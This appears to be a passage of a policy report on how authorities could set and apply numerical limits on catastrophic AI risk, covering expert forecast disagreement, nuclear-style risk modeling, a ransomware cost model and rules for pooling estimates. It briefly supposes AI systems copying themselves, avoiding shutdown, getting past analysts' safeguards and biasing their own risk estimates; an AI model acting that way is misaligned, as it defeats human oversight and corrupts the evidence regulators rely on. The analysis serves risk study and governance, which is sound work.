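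The remaining disagreement is still large. The participants in the 2023 project spent weeks on the same question, with the same deadline for the event, and understood one another, yet their final estimates differed by a factor of about 170. Their near-agreement about the next thousand years shows that much of the dispute is about timing and severity. That agreement is little help to an authority deciding about systems that developers want to release this year. A government that expects AI to displace humans in 2045 will see far more reason to delay those systems than one that expects it in 2450.

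### What an authority could do with the estimates

Almost all of the estimates cover AI as a whole, including systems nobody has built, so they cannot show whether a particular system meets a limit. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems are not capable of making humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Someone could accept that finding and still agree with Hubinger about the next decade. A developer could agree with Irving and apply for approval of its current model without contradicting itself.

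Expert estimates give an authority good reason to reject the claim that informed people consider the danger negligible. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 project found their own estimates worryingly high, even though their median was 0.12%. Nobody can show that this figure is correct, but the sceptics had little reason to exaggerate, since they were mostly chosen for their forecasting records, had heard the case for worry at length and did not accept most of it.

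A comparison between two estimates from the same people deserves more trust than either estimate alone. If a forecaster is generally gloomy, the gloom raises both estimates and partly cancels out in the comparison. The 2026 panel's view that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely is therefore more trustworthy than either the 2% or the 10%. The Delphi experts' view that practical measures would nearly halve the risk from dangerous capabilities is weaker evidence, because Saeri and colleagues left the measures vague and experts may have imagined different policies.

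The studies can also help an authority choose its tests. The sceptics said they would worry more if evaluators found AI systems that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and the worried group said it would worry less if years passed without such a finding. Governments that disagree about the probability could adopt that test and write down beforehand how each result should change the rules. Most of the questions from the 2023 project resolve in 2030, along with the next batch from the tournament. The Institute leaves open how far people should trust a group's estimates for 2100 if that group proves right about 2030.

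## Whether risk models can narrow the disagreement

After weeks of discussion, the sceptics' and the worried experts' estimates in the 2023 project, which were for one very large event, still differed by a factor of about 170. With a risk model, analysts set out the steps that lead to a harm, estimate the probability of each and multiply. If a catastrophe takes four steps and two people differ by a factor of four on each, always in the same direction, their totals differ by a factor of 256. If evidence about each step cuts their difference to a factor of two, the totals differ by a factor of 16. Whether this works for AI depends on how much evidence there is about the steps and whether the analysts have found the right ones.

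### What nuclear engineers learned

Engineers call the method probabilistic risk assessment. According to a workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, its first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The analysts drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree's branches.

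In a hypothetical reactor, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then needs at least one of two pumps, each of which independently fails one time in 100, so both fail one time in 10,000. If the containment building also fails one time in ten, the chance of a large release is one in 100 million per year. But if both pumps run on a single power supply that fails one time in 1,000, emergency cooling fails about 11 times in 10,000, and the chance of a release rises to about one in nine million. An analyst who overlooked the power supply would underestimate the risk by a factor of 11, even if every other number were right.

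The 1975 analysts put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought their probabilities were right to within a factor of about five. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but concluded that the analysts had greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because of thin data and poor statistics. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

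Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. The analysts of 1975 had ranked small leaks and operator errors above the huge pipe breaks that most worried regulators, so their ranking had been useful even though their estimate of the total risk was not. The Commission returned to the method. In 1988 it asked the companies running the plants to search each one for its own weak points, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using risk assessments alongside its older rules, which require certain safeguards and backups however unlikely an accident is estimated to be.

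*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. It calls for the same combination in AI, but concedes that developers can hardly give firm guarantees about systems whose workings they cannot explain.

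### Estimating in bands

The reactor analysts could start from a list of parts, but nobody can divide a modern AI system into components with known failure rates, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

The alternative proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues starts with a structured list of what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors work forward from an ability to a harm, and backward from a harm to the abilities needed to cause it. They then place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, write down their assumptions, and combine the results into a report card. The bands are coarse, for example a factor of ten wide, because the researchers think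 exact probabilities can't be estimated without historical data.

Working through a list in this way should reveal dangers that assessors would miss if they considered only commonly discussed attacks. Bands also make agreement easier, since two people who differ by a factor of three may well choose the same one. But bands widen quickly when analysts multiply them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the formula that Wisakanto's group suggests for likelihood, which multiplies the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If an assessor knows each of these only to within a factor of ten, the highest possible product is a thousand times the lowest. The errors may partly cancel, but that range is wider than the gap between the two groups in the 2023 project.

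### A ransomware attack in numbers

SaferAI, which argues for numerical limits, has also tried to estimate the risks. Its method, described by Murray and colleagues, multiplies how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the chance that every step succeeds, and the harm that results. Analysts first estimate these three quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how AI would change the estimates.

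The analysts tie each figure to tasks from a standard test so that the answers can be used for future systems. Typically, they ask how likely a crime group with full access to an AI system is to succeed in writing a certain kind of malware if a given coding task is the hardest the system can solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them. A computer draws a value for every step from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts to get a range for the total. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the analysts secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

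*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It gives the full working for one, in which crime groups of about ten people break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The table shows the estimates for this attack without AI. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles. For the last three rows, they come from multiplying or adding the published ranges.

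| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attacks per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |
| Damage per successful attack | $350,000 | $815,000 | $1.9 million |
| Total damage per year | $29,000 | $102 million | $16 billion |

The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, such as getting into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%) and gaining administrator rights (70%). At that rate, ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year would succeed about 128 times in total.

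The low and high totals apply only if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, many cancel. In that case, a rough calculation that treats each range as symmetric on a logarithmic scale gives a 90% range whose top is about 150 times its bottom. That is nearly as wide as the gap between the sceptics and the worried experts, even though it concerns an ordinary crime on which police and security companies have years of records.

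The records don't contain the figures the analysts need, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. To estimate the number of groups, Murray's team started with about 700 partners of ransomware gangs and assumed that 200 of them were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of these attack businesses of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in by the route in question, which leaves about ten groups.

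Because Murray and colleagues published their calculations, outsiders can check them. In one, they estimate 350 attacks per group per year by assuming that about 10% succeed. Using their later success rate of 6.4% would raise that estimate to nearly 550, above the top of their range. They also compared their results with actual ransom payments. They estimate that each group collects about $2.1 million a year, or about $600 million across all attackers, which is not far from the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024.

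### The effect of AI

The analysts estimated that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the yearly damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware example, the most likely number of groups rises from 10 to 12, with a range of 4 to 58. With an AI system that could solve every task in the tests, it rises to about 18, with a range of 5 to 64. The estimated effect of AI is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty about it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

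Estimates of marginal risk also varied by more than a factor of ten in some cases, depending on whether they came from people or from an AI model simulating experts, so a limit on marginal risk would not avoid the problem.

The estimated damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The AI model's rationale was that today's tools might hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the worst outcomes and lowered the average. An authority that took these results at face value might conclude that AI makes espionage less harmful, even though part of the fall comes from how the ranges were drawn.

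The results also cannot show whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The analysts assumed that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, because users still find ways around the safeguards of even the leading models. They also assumed that defenders do not improve.

### People and simulated experts

The analysts used an AI model because suitable people are scarce. Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached, nine agreed to take part, and this group estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, the analysts had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

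For the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities for each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, and they sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense. The human experts became less certain as they considered more capable systems, but the simulated experts did not.

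The simulated experts' close agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate, since Kauk found similar clustering when language models estimated the chance of human extinction. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of technology that the analysts are assessing. A more capable model might detect the purpose of its answers, which could bias its estimates. Even without such bias, governments might refuse to accept an AI system's estimates of AI risk.

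The human experts also had weaknesses. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but some of the nine gave narrow ones. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about the probabilities of steps, though probabilities have less room to vary because they cannot exceed 100%.

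The analysts found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree. If most of it had come from one factor, governments could have paid for research on that factor and expected their estimates to converge.

### Steps that depend on one another

Two analysts can agree on the probability of every step and still disagree about the probability that all of them succeed. If three steps each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, all three succeed one time in 1,000. If all three instead depend only on the same ability, and the AI system has a 10% chance of having it, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that all three succeed is one in ten.

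Most current models of AI risk treat their estimates as independent, according to Jackson and colleagues. This is a serious problem because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it from security software. Modelling such relationships is laborious, since five estimates form ten pairs that might be related, and ten estimates form 45. Analysts would have little evidence about most of these relationships, so modelling them could add more uncertainty than it removes.

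In the SaferAI method, experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and they know how well the AI system did on the tests. This captures some of the dependence. But the method does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably try if success became easier.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) build their model around such links, using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each condition depends on the conditions that feed into it. They map the factors that together determine whether a threat passes a limit, including the strength of the defences, rather than following one attack step by step. Their worked example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get passwords or money. The result would be a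 probability that could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment, and analysts could update it as test results and incident reports came in.

In a network of this kind, a condition that depends on ten others, each either true or false, needs a separate probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. The workshop's participants doubted that so much detail was worthwhile when the data are poor, since it can make a guess look like a measurement. The standard form of the network also has no loops, so it cannot show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

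### From crime to catastrophe

This approach works best for misuse. In cybersecurity, analysts have a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, records of past attacks and rough totals to check their results against. They can also test how well novices carry out part of an attack with and without AI, then compare their findings with experts' estimates for that part. Analysts have less data on biological weapons, but researchers have estimated how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI enabled a given share of science undergraduates to make a dangerous virus. The lack of attacks in recent years also puts an upper limit on the baseline risk.

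Even for misuse, the existing estimates are not probabilities of catastrophe. The ransomware figure is an average over 128 attacks that cost less than $1 million each, so it gives almost no information about the chance of a single attack that closes a country's hospitals for a month. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total harm where rare, extreme events cause much of it. They recommend modelling those events separately but did not do so, and an authority concerned with catastrophe would need those models.

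They intend their method to cover loss of control as well, but have tested it thoroughly only on cyberattacks. Loss of control has no baseline without AI, no catalogue of methods and no record of comparable events. The system might also try to get past the safeguards the analysts were counting on. Tests could show whether a system can carry out some of the steps, such as copying itself to another computer. It is much harder to see how to estimate the probability that a capable system pursues a dangerous aim in the first place, which was one of the main points on which the sceptics and the worried experts disagreed.

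The two sides would also draw different diagrams. A sceptic might list five things that all have to happen before people lose control of AI, give each a 50% chance, and arrive at about 3%. A worried expert could accept that calculation but reply that there are ten such routes. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 27%. Nobody can count the routes, so the two sides could agree on every number in the sceptic's model and still reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of about nine.

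Analysts in many fields allow for unlisted routes by adding a small extra probability, called a leak term. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that they have not listed every route. The workshop's participants concluded that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk.

Checking the models is also difficult, because there are no past AI catastrophes to test them against. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as changing an uncertain estimate to see whether the conclusion changes. They also recommend that several teams build models on different assumptions. If the teams disagree about the total risk but agree that one safeguard would help more than another, an authority could act on that ranking. The Reactor Safety Study proved most useful in this way.

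### When the calculation is wrong

A model that covered every route could still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability is only the probability of the event if the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

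A report might put the yearly risk of catastrophe from an AI system at one in ten million. A careful reader might think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. The possible flaw then contributes about one in 100,000 to the risk, and the reported figure contributes about one in ten million. The reader's total estimate is therefore about a hundred times the reported figure.

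One in 1,000 is a low estimate of how often experts make serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

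A risk estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the arithmetic, the model or the theory behind the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The theory is the larger worry when estimating the risk of losing control of AI, because no established theory predicts what a highly capable AI system will try to do.

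Physicists have much better theories and still face the same objection. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that a particle collider could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. One physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A risk that small would be negligible, but the chance of an error in the reasoning behind the estimate is vastly larger.

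One objection is that a flaw could equally mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is already tiny, almost any other figure would be higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so nothing could ever pass. They answer that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million, and in the AI example the contribution from flaws falls from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. However, two AI risk models are unlikely to be independent if they rely on the same tests, the same few experts and the same list of scenarios.

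The formula also shows that the original disagreement would reappear in estimates of the risk if the report is wrong. Two governments might accept the report's figure of one in ten million and agree that it has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. One of them thinks AI is fairly harmless and puts the risk at one in a million if the report is wrong, while the other puts it at 10%. The first government's total is still about one in ten million, but the second's is one in 10,000, a thousand times higher.

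Possible flaws in a risk model matter much less when the calculated risk is high. If analysts put the risk at 10%, a one in 1,000 chance that they are wrong hardly changes the figure. An authority could therefore rely on a risk model more safely to refuse a system than to approve one. If the risk from only some of the routes to disaster already exceeds the limit, adding the missing routes can only raise it, so the authority has good reason to refuse unless the analysts overestimated the routes they included. If the calculated risk is below the limit, the authority still has to judge what the analysts missed.

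## When disagreement about the probability changes the decision

Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe changes an authority's decision only when the highest probability it will accept falls between the estimates. If every estimate is above that limit, everyone votes to refuse, and if every estimate is below it, everyone votes to approve. In either case, the authority does not need to know whose estimate is right.

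### Four estimates and three limits

Four median estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute show where disagreement about the probability changes the decision. The superforecasters' and experts' estimates are for extinction and come from the 2022 tournament. The sceptics' and worried experts' estimates are their initial ones from the 2023 project, which counted the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

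A yearly limit calls for a yearly rate. If the risk is the same every year and the total chance over *T* years is *P*, the yearly rate *r* satisfies

(1 − *r*)^*T* = 1 − *P*

For the worried experts, *P* is 25% and *T* is the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, so *r* is about 3.7 in 1,000. The figures in the last column of the table apply if a single system accounts for 1% of the total risk.

| Group | By 2100 | Per year, all AI | Per year, one system |
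|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 1.3 in 100,000 | 0.13 in a million |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 4.9 in 100,000 | 0.49 in a million |
| Experts | 3% | 3.9 in 10,000 | 3.9 in a million |
| Worried experts | 25% | 3.7 in 1,000 | 37 in a million |

For AI as a whole, all four groups' rates are above a limit of one in a million per year and below a limit of one in a hundred, so their disagreement about the probability would not change the decision under either limit. It would change the decision under a limit of one in ten thousand, because the sceptics and superforecasters would accept the risk and the other two groups would not. Under Russell's limit of one in 100 million, all four groups would reject the risk, since even the sceptics' rate is 1,300 times the limit.

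Few people think the risk is the same every year, though. Suppose the worried experts expected nearly all of it to fall in the 2040s. The rate in that decade would be about 2.8% per year, which exceeds even the limit of one in a hundred, while today's rate might be low enough to meet the limit of one in a million. The same 25% estimate could then support approval now and refusal later.

### One system among many

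An approval authority would judge one system at a time. If that system accounts for 1% of the total risk, every group's rate falls by a factor of 100. The limit of one in ten thousand then no longer divides the groups, since all four would approve the system. The limit of one in a million now does, since the sceptics and superforecasters would approve it and both groups of experts would not.

The 1% is an assumption, and no survey described so far included a question about the real figure. Under a limit of one in a million, all four groups would refuse a system that accounted for more than about 8% of the total risk, and all four would approve one that accounted for less than about 0.03%. Between those shares, the decision depends on which group's estimate the authority uses.

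People can also disagree about the share, sometimes by enough to reverse their positions. A sceptic who thinks today's best system carries 10% of the total risk would put its risk at 1.3 in a million per year and refuse it. A worried expert who thinks nearly all of the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet might give today's system a share of 0.01%. The expert would then put its risk at about 0.4 in a million per year and approve it.

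It is not even clear how to define a system's share of the total risk. Suppose a fairly harmless system helps its developer build a dangerous successor. If assessors count the successor's risk against both systems, the shares add up to more than 100%. If they count it only against the successor, the authority may approve a long series of harmless-looking steps towards a system it would have refused.

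### Pooling two estimates

When a limit falls between the estimates, the authority could pool them into one figure by a fixed rule, such as taking the average. Suppose states would accept a total risk of 5% by 2100, while sceptics estimate 0.1% and worried experts estimate 25%. The average is 12.6%, which is above the limit.

A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999 and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

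√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 0.018

This corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, well within the limit. The verdict has changed although neither group changed its mind.

The problem would remain if the groups had unequal weights. With averaging, the pooled risk exceeds 5% if the worried experts get more than about 20% of the weight, whereas with the geometric mean they would need more than about 68%.

The two rules differ mainly in how they treat very low estimates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that the geometric method gives serious weight to experts' low probabilities, while averaging does not. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the average would hardly move, but the geometric mean would drop from 1.8% to 0.06%. The same work reports that the geometric method has also typically done better on real forecasts.

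*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging experts' probabilities because decisions depend on probabilities. If one expert puts a disaster at 1% and another at one in a billion, the decision depends mostly on the chance that the first expert is right. An unreliable forecaster can also lower the geometric mean as far as they like, but can move the average of a large group only slightly. One reader replied that if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the average is about one in 100, which makes the tickets look like a bargain.

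The better rule may depend on what the experts know. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) consider averaging a fair way to represent a group's opinions but a poor way to use its evidence. They recommend the geometric method for people who interpret the same evidence differently. With that method, the group gets the same answer whether its members revise their estimates for new evidence before pooling or pool first and revise the result. With averaging, the order can matter, so someone could influence the result by choosing when to disclose a fact.

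When people have separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result. If several climate experts each reach 90% from private evidence, the group should be more than 90% sure. But the combined probability depends heavily on what everyone believed before seeing the evidence. If the sceptics and the worried experts had both started from 50%, their combined evidence would imply a risk of about 0.03%, lower than either group's estimate. If both had started from 0.01%, it would imply 77%, because each group's evidence would have raised its estimate.

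The participants in the 2023 project discussed the same arguments for eight weeks, so their evidence was largely shared, which favours the geometric mean. However, the arithmetic mean is right if one group basically understands the situation and the authority cannot tell which. A 50% chance that the true risk is 25% makes the total risk at least 12.5%. The authority seems to be in that position when one group expects AI to resemble past technologies and the other expects it to resemble the arrival of humans among large mammals. The forecasting record cannot show which mean is better here, because no question about human extinction has ever resolved in favour of extinction.

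Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), conclude that no pooling method suits every occasion. They also describe reporting the range, here 0.1% to 25%, instead of a single figure. This is more honest, but the authority must then decide how to act on it.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A probability also doesn't show how much its author claims to know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of CSET proposes that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

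He illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. *Belief* measures the evidence for an event, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the evidence against it. Two sides are blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is your ignorance about the unseen sides.

An expert's view of catastrophe then consists of three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and plausibility is *C* + *I*. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

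*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

With this formula, two groups can have exactly the same belief and still give probabilities 250 times apart. Lohn offers these figures for the 2023 project:

| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried experts | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | nearly 100% | 25% |

On these figures, both groups think there is hardly any evidence that a catastrophe will happen. They disagree about how much evidence there is against it and how much is unknown. Researchers could investigate that disagreement by asking the sceptics what evidence reassures them.

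Lohn claims only that this is mathematically possible. Nobody asked the groups for the extra numbers, and he thinks the reasons they gave point to different beliefs.

If his figures were right, both groups would approve under a 5% limit on belief and refuse under a 5% limit on plausibility. Their 250-fold disagreement would no longer affect the verdict, but the authority would have to choose between the two limits. That choice is the old dispute over the burden of proof, because a limit on belief allows AI until someone produces evidence of danger, while a limit on plausibility forbids it until someone produces evidence of safety.

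### Testing the conversion

Lohn's example depends on his formula, which assumes that the missing evidence would look like the evidence people already have. This is reasonable for the die, where one in three of the visible sides has a star. It is much less reasonable for the worried experts, because in his example they don't know 99.8% of what they would need to know, and the formula gets 25% from the remaining 0.2%.

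Another method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes:

*p* = *C* + *I*/2

The worried experts' probability then rises from 25% to about 50%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to about 25%. The gap shrinks from 250-fold to twofold, though neither group has changed its beliefs.

Philippe Smets, who developed this method, argues in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) that any other conversion would lead to irrational bets. But Cuzzolin (2022) reviews several rival conversions in *The intersection probability*, one of which matches Lohn's formula, and proposes another. His method starts with each outcome's lowest possible probability and adds the same fraction of the gap between its lowest and highest. With only two outcomes, that fraction is a half, so his method also gives the worried experts about 50%.

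The equal split has its own weakness, because the result depends on how people list the outcomes. If the analysts divide catastrophe into extinction and collapse, there are three outcomes instead of two, so catastrophe receives two thirds of the ignorance and the worried experts' probability rises to 67%. An authority that collected all three numbers from its experts could publish them as they are, but if its limit were a probability, its rules would have to specify both how to convert the numbers and which outcomes to list.

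### Combining the experts' evidence

Lohn works through two rules for combining experts' estimates. In his example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of safety, while the other is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of safety. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe (0.15 × 0.20) and 0.68 for agreement on safety (0.85 × 0.80). The remaining 0.29 is conflict.

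Suppose two experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe, and both assign the remainder to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between them and scales up what is left, so the combined belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%. If the experts had instead assigned the remainder to "don't know", there would be no conflict, and both rules would give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. An authority that recorded only "15%" and "20%" could not tell which calculation to use.

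For the sceptics and the worried experts, the decision depends on which rule the authority uses to combine their estimates. If neither group admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a probability of about 0.03%, which is well below a 5% limit. Multiplying their estimates from a starting point of 50% gives the same result. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.025% and a plausibility of 25%, which leaves the authority with nearly the whole range it started with.

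Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results when experts disagree strongly. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, recount an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule treats the tumour as certain because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

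Yager's rule avoids this by treating the doctors' conflict as ignorance, but its result can depend on the order in which analysts combine the experts' figures. Analysts can avoid that problem by keeping the original figures and combining them all at once.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Suppose ten people read the same essay, and each assigns 10% belief to catastrophe and leaves the other 90% unassigned. Either rule would treat them as ten separate sources and give a combined belief of 65%. Lohn recommends a version of the geometric method for experts who share evidence, which would keep the figure at 10%. AI experts read many of the same papers and one another's estimates, so an authority would usually need that version.

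Lohn admits that the combination rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities than with belief and plausibility. He cares more about helping people communicate risk than about measuring it accurately. His two questions help with communication even without those rules, and an authority could start asking them now.

### Decision rules for a range

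The authority could also keep all the estimates and adopt a rule for acting on them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) repeats a warning familiar to statisticians, that there is hardly ever a rule that is best whatever the truth turns out to be. Whichever rule the authority adopts will favour someone. The table applies four such rules to the four estimates from the start, with a limit of 5% by 2100.

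| Rule | Result | Verdict | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 25% | Refuse | The most worried member |
| Average | 7.1% | Refuse | Members with high estimates |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | Approve | Members with extreme estimates |
| Majority | Three of four accept | Approve | Members in the middle |

The effect of one extreme estimate depends on how the panel combines its members' estimates. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. If he joined the panel, the average would rise from 7.1% to about 26% and the geometric mean from 1.4% to 17%, but a majority of three to two would still accept the risk. If the new member instead said one in a billion, the average would fall only to 5.7%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. Under the geometric mean, a government that wanted approvals could therefore make them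 more likely by appointing someone with an extremely low estimate.

The worst-case rule gives the most worried member a veto. It has some support in legal theory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. But a pure worst-case rule may leave no role for evidence. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) models a choice between a familiar policy and a new one that might turn out worse, and the worst-case rule always keeps the familiar policy, whatever the data show. Applied to AI, the rule would favour those content with the status quo until someone could rule out catastrophe entirely.

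States also have to agree on what the worst case is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers heads of government deciding on a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly rejecting it could result in extinction, while wrongly signing it means they lose the benefits of advanced AI and may fall behind countries that stay out. A government that expects those countries to build superintelligence anyway might see extinction as the worst case whether or not it signs, so the worst-case rule would not help it choose.

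### Weighing the benefits

A treaty like this covers AI as a whole, so the surveys bear on it more directly than on the approval of one system. Suppose that continuing development brings one unit of benefit if no catastrophe follows and costs *L* units if one does, and that halting brings neither benefit nor risk. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, continuing is worth

(1 − *p*) − *p* × *L*

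Halting is better once *L* exceeds 3 if the probability is the worried experts' 25%, and once *L* exceeds 999 if it is the sceptics' 0.1%. The 250-fold disagreement therefore changes the decision only for governments that consider the catastrophe between 3 and 999 times as bad as the benefits are good. A government that considers extinction 10,000 times as bad should halt even if it believes the sceptics, provided a halt would remove the risk.

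Another rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the one that would be best if the true risk were known. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse it with the worst-case rule, though the two agree only in special cases. If *L* is 5, continuing is worth −0.5 at a risk of 25% and about 1 at a risk of 0.1%. The worst-case rule favors halting, because halting is worth 0 and continuing could be worth −0.5. Minimax regret favors continuing, because continuing could fall short of the best choice by up to 0.5, while halting could fall short by up to about 1.

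A government using minimax regret would halt once *L* passes about 7, and so would one that averages the two estimates. Few people would consider extinction only seven times as bad as the benefits of AI are good, so both rules support the worried experts' position on extinction. For smaller disasters with the same range of estimates, both rules could support the developers' position.

Majority voting ignores how strongly members disagree. Three members who put the risk just under the limit would outvote two who put it at 90%. Majority voting also needs a rule for ties, and that rule could easily decide real cases. With the limit set at one in ten thousand per year for all AI, the four groups would split two against two. That tie would stop development if approval requires a majority, but allow it if refusal requires one.

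## Whether governments would accept a common estimate

An authority can combine estimates by a fixed rule only if its member states accept those estimates. Governments and scientists have dealt with unmeasurable probabilities before. They set limits on the chance of contaminating another planet with life from Earth, and they argued over the chance that a laboratory virus would start a pandemic.

### A limit for contaminating Mars

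Scientists looking for life on Mars could mistake bacteria carried there by spacecraft for Martian life. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, therefore sets standards for how clean spacecraft should be. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* dates the first numerical limits to 1964. COSPAR wanted less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a craft meant to land carried even one living organism. It wanted no more than a 3 in 100,000 chance that an unsterilised craft meant only to pass or orbit a planet would hit it.

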